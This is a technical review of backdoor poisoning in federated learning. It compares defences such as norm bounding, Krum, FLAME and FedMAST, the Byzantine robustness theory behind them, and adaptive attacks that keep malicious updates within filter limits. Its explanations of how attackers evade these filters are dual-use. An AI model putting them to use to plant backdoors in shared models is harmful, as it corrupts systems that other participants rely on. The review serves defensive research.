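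A server with some clean data of its own can speed up the forgetting by fine-tuning the model after each round. Fenaux and colleagues write the result as

$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,T(w, f)$$

where $w$ is the averaged model, $T(w,f)$ is that model after training on the clean dataset $f$, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $T(w,f)$ contained nothing of the backdoor, $\gamma = 0.5$ would halve the shift in every round. The total would then never exceed the contribution of a single round, which is 0.022 $S$ in the example. But training on $f$ starts from the backdoored model, and gentle steps on clean data may leave a perpendicular shift almost untouched. The method that Fenaux and colleagues adapted uses a high learning rate for part of the fine-tuning. In federated models this often destroyed the weights, so they added gradient clipping.

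Fenaux and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and filtering have opposite weaknesses. Filters stop updates that deviate strongly from honest ones, while fine-tuning removes small deviations but needs so many steps to remove large ones that it risks lowering accuracy on clean data. If fine-tuning can remove deviations larger than the filter lets through, no deviation gets past both defenses. They offer this overlap as a conjecture. Their measure of deviation describes a single round, so the argument is more convincing if the server fine-tunes in every round than if it waits until the end, when it has to remove everything that has accumulated.

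### Honest clients determine how strict the limit can be

The server must choose $c$ so that honest updates pass. Suppose every honest update consists of a shared part of length 1 and noise of length 3, perpendicular to the shared part and to every other client's noise. Each update then has a norm of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with the shared direction. A rule that accepts these updates lets an attacker use 95% of $S$ perpendicular to the shared direction.

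A malicious client can then send a perpendicular part of length 3, as the honest clients do. Among 20 clients, this moves the average by 0.15 per round, or 15% of the length of the shared part. If the honest noise were only a seventh as long as the shared part, the server could set $c$ at 0.99 and leave 14% of $S$ free. Variation among honest clients therefore limits detection, since the noisier group gives an attacker with the same knowledge and abilities nearly seven times as large a share of $S$.

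If the noise in each honest update is three times as long as the part the updates share, pairs of honest updates have a cosine of 0.1. Wan and colleagues found pairs with cosines as low as −0.54, so this assumption about noise is not extreme.

Honest variation plays the same role in the theory of Byzantine clients, which may send the server anything at all. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L\|^2$, where $\nabla L$ is the mean honest gradient. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a good model for the honest clients if the malicious share is

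$$\frac{f}{n} \ge \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

When $B = 0$, the limit is the familiar one half. If differences between clients' data make the noise three times as long as the shared part, $B^2$ is 9 and the limit falls to one in 11. Among 20 clients, one malicious client is within that limit but two exceed it.

The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same updates. In one, a small group of clients is honest but has unusual data. In the other, that group is malicious and another group is honest. Whatever model the server produces will be wrong in at least one case. Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. All the robust averaging rules they tested failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

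The theorem is about the loss on honest data, which can be very low even in a backdoored model. Staying below the limit therefore does not rule out a backdoor.

Some defences try to reduce the variation among honest updates before filtering. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that an aggregation rule that ignores what each client sent in earlier rounds can't be relied on to reach the best model. Small deviations hidden in the noise can then add up, and an error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ can remain however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the share of clients that are malicious, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. The error is largest when the loss is flat, because honest gradients then do the least to correct it.

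The proposed remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. With a weight of 0.9 on the past, averaging shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 4.4. In the example, the noise falls from 3 to 0.69, the honest cosine rises to 0.82, and the free part falls from 95% to 57%. The attacker's consistent push does not average out. The remedy requires the malicious clients to stay the same throughout, because a client's history is useless if attackers can take on new identities in each round.

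Momentum doesn't help against persistent differences between clients, such as when one has bird photographs and another has car photographs. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that momentum removes the lasting error caused by sampling noise, but that the error caused by differences in data is unavoidable. For a robust rule whose squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the honest variance, this unavoidable error is of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$.

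Persistent differences between clients can lower accuracy even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients, on data where some digits were much rarer than others. When the clients had different data, accuracy fell from 98% to 90% with Krum and from 98% to 80% with a median taken separately for each parameter. It stayed at 99% with plain averaging. Under the robust rules, the model had learned only the common digits.

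One proposal is to average the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. Groups of four would halve the length of the noise in the example, raising the honest cosine to 0.55 and lowering the free part to 83%. But the one malicious client among 20 would affect one group in five.

### Distance and the number of parameters

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) shows that large models give an attacker another advantage over rules based on distance. The result assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution with limited variance, and that the attacker can see everything. If honest updates typically differ by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, the distance between two of them is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the rule has to tolerate distances of that size. A difference concentrated in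 a few parameters can produce the same distance as one spread over all of them. The margin this leaves the attacker grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 3,300 for a model with 11 million parameters.

The number of parameters, $d$, affects how large $S$ is compared with the usual change in any one parameter, but it doesn't appear in the formula $S\sqrt{1-c^2}$. El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with a rule called Bulyan, which selects updates by distance and then, for each parameter, averages only the values closest to the median. This shrinks the margin in each parameter to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Bulyan needs at least $4f + 3$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so it can tolerate four in a group of 20.

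*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee. Its method, RandEigen, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes the updates that lie far out along it, and repeats. The limit on the error of the average is proportional to $\sqrt{\|\Sigma\|}$, where $\|\Sigma\|$ is the variance of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most, and does not grow with $d$, apart from possible logarithmic factors. Earlier methods with such a guarantee took time proportional to at least $d^2$, which is impractical for neural networks, while RandEigen's running time grows almost linearly with $d$. The proof assumes that fewer than one in 12 updates are malicious.

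This guarantee also depends on how much honest clients vary, and it can be weak when there are few clients. In the example with 19 honest clients, each client's noise has length 3 and points in its own direction. The variance along each of those directions is about 9/19, so the guarantee allows an error on the order of 0.69, and the malicious client needs only 0.15. The malicious client is no more of an outlier in its direction than each honest client is in its own.

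Lee and colleagues state that their defence limits the error in each step, but that an attack might still succeed overall while barely biasing any step. This could happen if the small biases add up over rounds.

### Triggers that are natural features

All these limits assume that a backdoor makes an update unusual. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that it doesn't have to. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. Some triggers work even without poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

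They support the claim that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack with these examples rather than a proof. In federated learning, an honest client with many photographs of cats in hats may send the same update as a malicious client, in which case no choice of $S$ and $c$ will separate the two. The tennis ball is less of a problem for a defender who watches training, because the attacker gains nothing by poisoning the data and leaves no malicious gradient to find.

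A defender can respond with an assumption that a successful attacker would find hard to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that has it changes the model's output on other examples that have it. For each CIFAR-10 experiment, they estimated this by training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data. They then removed the 10% or 20% of examples that seemed to contain the strongest feature and trained a new model.

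They tested this in eight settings, four of which kept the correct labels. Without a defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered pictures correctly. The defence raised this to between 83% and 85%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The assumption initially failed in one setting with 5% of the data poisoned. Each random half of the dataset still contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets solved the problem.

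A federated server couldn't use this method without the clients' data. The assumption can also fail if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, and the method would then remove the wrong examples. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one. A defender may disagree, because the weaker one is the one an attacker planted and intends to use.

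## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the filters described so far were tested against attackers who did not take them into account. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps its updates within the range that the defence accepts. Fenaux and colleagues designed adaptive attacks on 13 federated defences and ran seven of those attacks. They also proposed a theory of why single defences fail and which pairs of defences might withstand attack.

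### A theory based on deviation

The theory sorts defences into two types by the size of the deviation $\delta$ they can stop, where $\delta$ is again the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. The first type, which Fenaux and colleagues call the anvil, covers detection and robust aggregation, and stops any backdoor whose deviation is above a threshold $\delta_1$. The second type, the hammer, removes any backdoor whose deviation is below a threshold $\delta_2$, for example by fine-tuning the averaged model on clean data.

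Suppose a filter stops deviations above 5 and fine-tuning removes those below 3. An attack with a deviation of 4 survives both. If fine-tuning removed everything below 6, no attack would survive both. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture this overlap, $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$. A second defence of the same type would not help, because it covers the same end of the range.

The arguments for the two thresholds are informal, and a single distance does not capture the direction of a shift. Fine-tuning may leave a shift almost unchanged if its direction matters little for clean data, so the threshold $\delta_2$ could depend on the backdoor as well as on the defence.

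### Single defences and pairs

Fenaux and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. Their attacker knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. They chose this extreme case because, as in cryptography, a defence that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. They count a defence as broken when the attack success rate exceeds 50%.

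The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence, first when the defence was used alone and then when it was followed by fine-tuning on clean data. Multi-Metrics scores each update by two distances and a cosine, and keeps the best-scoring 30%. Median-of-means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages for each parameter.

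| Defence | Clients needed, alone | Attack success | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
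| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 87.5% | | | |

One to four malicious clients were enough to break each defence used alone. With eight malicious clients, or 40% of all clients, the attack success rate was at least 98% in all seven cases. Three of the six pairs of defences remained unbroken even with eight.

"Unbroken" is a generous description, though, because part of the backdoor survived the adaptive attack, which succeeded 14% to 36% of the time. Fenaux and colleagues also ran four ordinary attacks against the same three pairs, again with eight malicious clients, and the success rate was 3% to 4% in 11 of the 12 combinations. An attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly may be satisfied with a success rate of one in three.

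Fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy in two of the three pairs. With eight malicious clients, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 74.9% for FLAME and from 79.9% to 76.0% for Krum. It rose by one point for Multi-Metrics.

The failed pairs fit the theory less well. The attack that broke median-of-means had a large deviation, and under the theory, a defence of the first type should stop every deviation above its threshold. But median-of-means only limits how far a malicious update can move the model, and a limited change repeated every round can still install a backdoor. The theory seems more accurate for methods that discard updates than for those that only limit them, and all three successful pairs include a method that discards updates.

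The three pairs also withstood the attack on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with attack success rates of 13% to 38%, and on MNIST, with 12% to 37%. On non-IID data, two malicious clients instead of four were enough to break Multi-Metrics used on its own. Breaking FLAME took four clients instead of two on non-IID data, and all eight on MNIST. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a small model on an easy task leaves less room to hide a backdoor.

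### How far the result can be trusted

The server in these tests has 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training set, drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. This is slightly less than an average client holds, and more data hardly helped. Fenaux and colleagues suggest the images could come from a trusted client, a public source or volunteers. But companies often choose federated learning because they can't collect representative data, and nobody has tested the pairs with clean data distributed differently from the clients' data.

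The server doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure the attack success rate to decide when to stop fine-tuning. It can only pick the point with the highest clean accuracy. In all 12 cases that Fenaux and colleagues checked, the attack success rate at that point was below 50%.

They did not run six of their 13 attacks, including those on AlignIns and MARS, two methods with some of the best published results. They expect these attacks to succeed because the six defences either rely on principles similar to those of the defences they broke or contain a component they broke. That is plausible, but they go further in their introduction and state that at most four malicious clients are needed to break all 13 defences.

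The claim that three pairs are undefeated also depends on how good the attacks were. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks they had designed for the filters. They argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the pair, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that passes the filter. That is true only if the size of the deviation alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. If its direction also matters, an attack designed for the pair could do better, so the experiments support the claim that the gap is closed but don't prove it.

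Pan and Tang respond to the same weakness of known measures by testing each model with random inputs that the defender keeps private.

### Does a hidden trace reappear elsewhere?

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, propose a defence that needs no clean data on the server. They argue that an attacker who suppresses one sign of a backdoor, while keeping the backdoor effective, shifts the trace to another sign. Their system, FedMAST, therefore measures many properties of each update at once. It computes 22 features, such as the norm, the cosine with the round's average, and the last layer's share of the change. It then compares each feature $x$ with those of the other clients in the round:

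$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data.

FedMAST also combines features in four fixed pairs. One pair joins the update's distance from past accepted updates with the size of its change in a late layer, because an attacker might keep the total change ordinary while concentrating it in that layer. For features $a$ and $b$, the pair's score is

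$$D = \sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$$

If both features are 2.5 units from the median, the score is 3.5, so the update could stay under a limit of 3 on each feature but exceed it on the pair. But if the attacker keeps one feature at the median, its $z$ is 0 and the score is just the other feature's distance from the median. The pair then adds nothing, even though the argument for using pairs is about attackers who suppress a feature. In a test against an attack that scales its updates, leaving out the pairs lowered the share of malicious updates caught from 99% to 92%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.8%.

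The server rejects an update if at least two of three scores are too high: the comparison within the round, the pair score and the comparison with past accepted updates. It also tracks whether the spread of singular values in each client's updates drifts steadily in one direction over time, and this measure alone can lead to rejection. When a round looks suspicious, the server uses the median of the accepted updates for each parameter instead of their average.

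Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They wrote an adaptive attack meant to reduce the signs FedMAST measures, and placed one malicious client in every round from 30 to 200. The table gives averages over the last 100 rounds.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
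| Plain averaging | 85.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 80.3% | 99.8% | 56% |
| AlignIns | 82.1% | 98.7% | 42% |
| FLAME | 90.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| FedMAST | 94.8% | 1.0% | 0% |

Their headline figures are slightly different: 1.5% for FedMAST, 32.8% for FLAME and over 99% for AlignIns and Multi-Krum. They describe these as results for the full 200 rounds and give 100% for plain averaging. The 100% figure can't be an average over the whole run, because 29 rounds without an attack would pull it down to about 86%. The averages over the last 100 rounds are safer to compare, and they give the same ranking.

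The gap between FedMAST and the other methods is large, but the same team designed the defence and the attack meant to defeat it. The attacker was also much weaker than the one in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. It could not see the honest updates, FedMAST's thresholds or its stored history, and had to estimate normal behaviour from models it trained itself. It also tried less hard to hide whenever the backdoor lost more than about half its strength.

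The attack failed to hide the signs it was meant to hide, as each of the three main scores still flagged at least 99.8% of its updates. The experiment therefore can't show where a trace would appear if an attacker succeeded. The drift measure flagged 52% of the updates, compared with 28% for the earlier attack on which this one was based, so the attempt at concealment may have added a new trace without removing the old ones.

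LGA, an existing attack that imitates the direction of honest updates layer by layer, provides better evidence for the claim. It mostly evaded the three main scores, which each flagged fewer than 2% of its updates, but the drift measure flagged 89%. When Subramanian and colleagues switched off the drift measure, LGA's success rate rose from 1% to 24%. However, LGA was not designed to evade FedMAST, and an attacker who knew about the drift measure could try to suppress the drift too. Subramanian and colleagues leave testing against such an attacker, and against attackers who return under new identities, for future work.

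FedMAST rejected 15% of honest updates in the adaptive test and 4% to 24% in tests of six other attacks. These errors were concentrated among a few clients. Across the six tests, five sets of client data accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, and FedMAST rejected 69% of the honest updates trained on them. With LGA and more varied data, it rejected 82% to 93% of the updates from the five worst-affected clients. Clean accuracy stayed high, but a model trained this way learns little from those clients.

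The main tests also gave FedMAST a record of 50 earlier rounds without any attack. Without this record, it accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and attack success reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 malicious updates after that. When half the clients in each round were malicious, LGA's success rate rose to 8%.

Both teams tested FLAME with a tenth of the clients malicious. The attacker who could see the honest updates succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the attacker who could not. The tests also used different attacks, networks and numbers of clients, so the gap is only weak evidence of how much seeing the updates helps. AlignIns, which had performed almost as well as a perfect filter in Xu and colleagues' tests, failed here against an attack designed for a different defence.

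### Attackers with realistic means

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that most research assumes attackers far more powerful than is realistic. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Based on surveys and discussions with experts, the researchers estimate that a realistic attacker could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients. To send updates they have crafted themselves, attackers must break into the device, which the researchers consider feasible for at most 0.01% of clients. For Gboard, that would still be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at their estimate of $25 for a cheap device.

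Random selection of clients weakens such an attacker further. In their largest experiment, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each round. If 0.01% of the clients are malicious, the server picks a malicious one in about one round in 200, or two or three times in a training run of 500 rounds. By contrast, the attackers modelled by Fenaux and colleagues and by Subramanian and colleagues can act in every round.

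Within these realistic limits, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. Norm bounding protected the model about as well as the other two, which need more computation. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending crafted updates, to see whether a slow attack would eventually succeed. Accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and not at all with Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean.

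These experiments test untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs, and their reassuring result does not carry over to backdoors. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, so an accuracy loss of less than one point is no evidence that a model is clean. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it fails as an untargeted attack even on an unprotected system. Their estimates of how many clients an attacker can control apply to both kinds of attack.

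Systems with few clients need a separate assessment. When banks or hospitals train a model together, 20 participants may all take part in every round, as in Fenaux and colleagues' setting. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider hand-made malicious updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That is a judgement about incentives, and a single participant who broke the contract would make up 5% of the group.

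In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 clients with varied data, devices and connections, and picked ten at random in each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and none of these scaled up their updates. The server used plain averaging with no defence, which reflects current practice, as 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms they list offer no protection against poisoning.

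The six backdoor attacks tested became much less reliable. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack based on rare inputs remained effective, while three others did far worse. On pictures and text, several attacks still had high success rates. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker, and success rates often fluctuated from round to round.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients for at least four of the ten selected each round to be malicious with 99% probability. Four in ten is the same share as the eight in 20 that Fenaux and colleagues allow. Chen and colleagues also consider it impractical for an attacker to see the honest updates first, because it would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the deadline.

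*DOPA* (2025) reports attack success rates of 70% to 100% in most scenarios with a single malicious client that takes part only occasionally. An attack designed to work with rare participation may therefore avoid much of the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in older attacks.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as realistic. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, selects clients at random because this is practical, but lets the attacker control 10% of them, a thousand times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for the same kind of attacker.

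The disagreement about norm bounding comes from these assumptions. Fenaux and colleagues broke it with a backdoor when one client in 20 was malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues found it sufficient to protect general accuracy when at most 0.1% of clients were malicious. Neither result shows how well norm bounding stops a backdoor when one client in 10,000 is malicious.

### What concealment costs the attacker

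Measuring how much concealment weakens an attack requires running the same attack with and without it against the same defence. Subramanian and colleagues come closest to this, because their adaptive attack extends an earlier one, BC-Layers. The extra concealment did not noticeably change the attack's success against either defence. Against Multi-Krum, both versions succeeded almost 100% of the time, and the filter accepted 57% of the original's updates and 56% of the adaptive version's. Against FedMAST, both succeeded about 1% of the time.

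In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, some defences hindered the attacker much more than others. Without any defence, one malicious client reached an attack success rate of 99.6%. Staying within Krum's limits lowered this by about two percentage points, and staying within those of norm bounding lowered it by nine. Multi-Metrics raised the number of malicious clients needed from one to four. Two clients could get past FLAME only with a much weaker backdoor, but eight brought the success rate back to 98%. Only a suitable filter followed by fine-tuning severely limited the attacker, holding even eight clients to 36% or less.

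A drop in clean accuracy can reveal an attack that passes the filter. In Subramanian and colleagues' test, plain averaging reached 85.7% accuracy, nine points below FedMAST, which had rejected every malicious update. A server that knew what accuracy to expect would notice such a loss. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect on the Purchase-100 shopping records, where one attack reached a high success rate only when clean accuracy collapsed. It is unclear from Fenaux and colleagues' figures whether the attack or the filter lowered accuracy, because filters such as Krum lower it even without an attack.

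Neither Fenaux and colleagues nor Subramanian and colleagues report how long a concealed backdoor lasts after the malicious clients leave. This duration matters most for an attacker whom the server rarely selects, since honest training may erase the backdoor before the attacker is selected again. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the average success rate over the last tenth of training, with its variation and the clean accuracy, because the rate in the final round alone may be unusually high by chance.

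Many papers omit basic figures. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds. Only nine reported how stealthy the attacks were, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet benchmark. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, although Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that papers almost never do.

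*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found six recurring flaws in their experimental setups. It re-tested three of the defences and found that such flaws had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.
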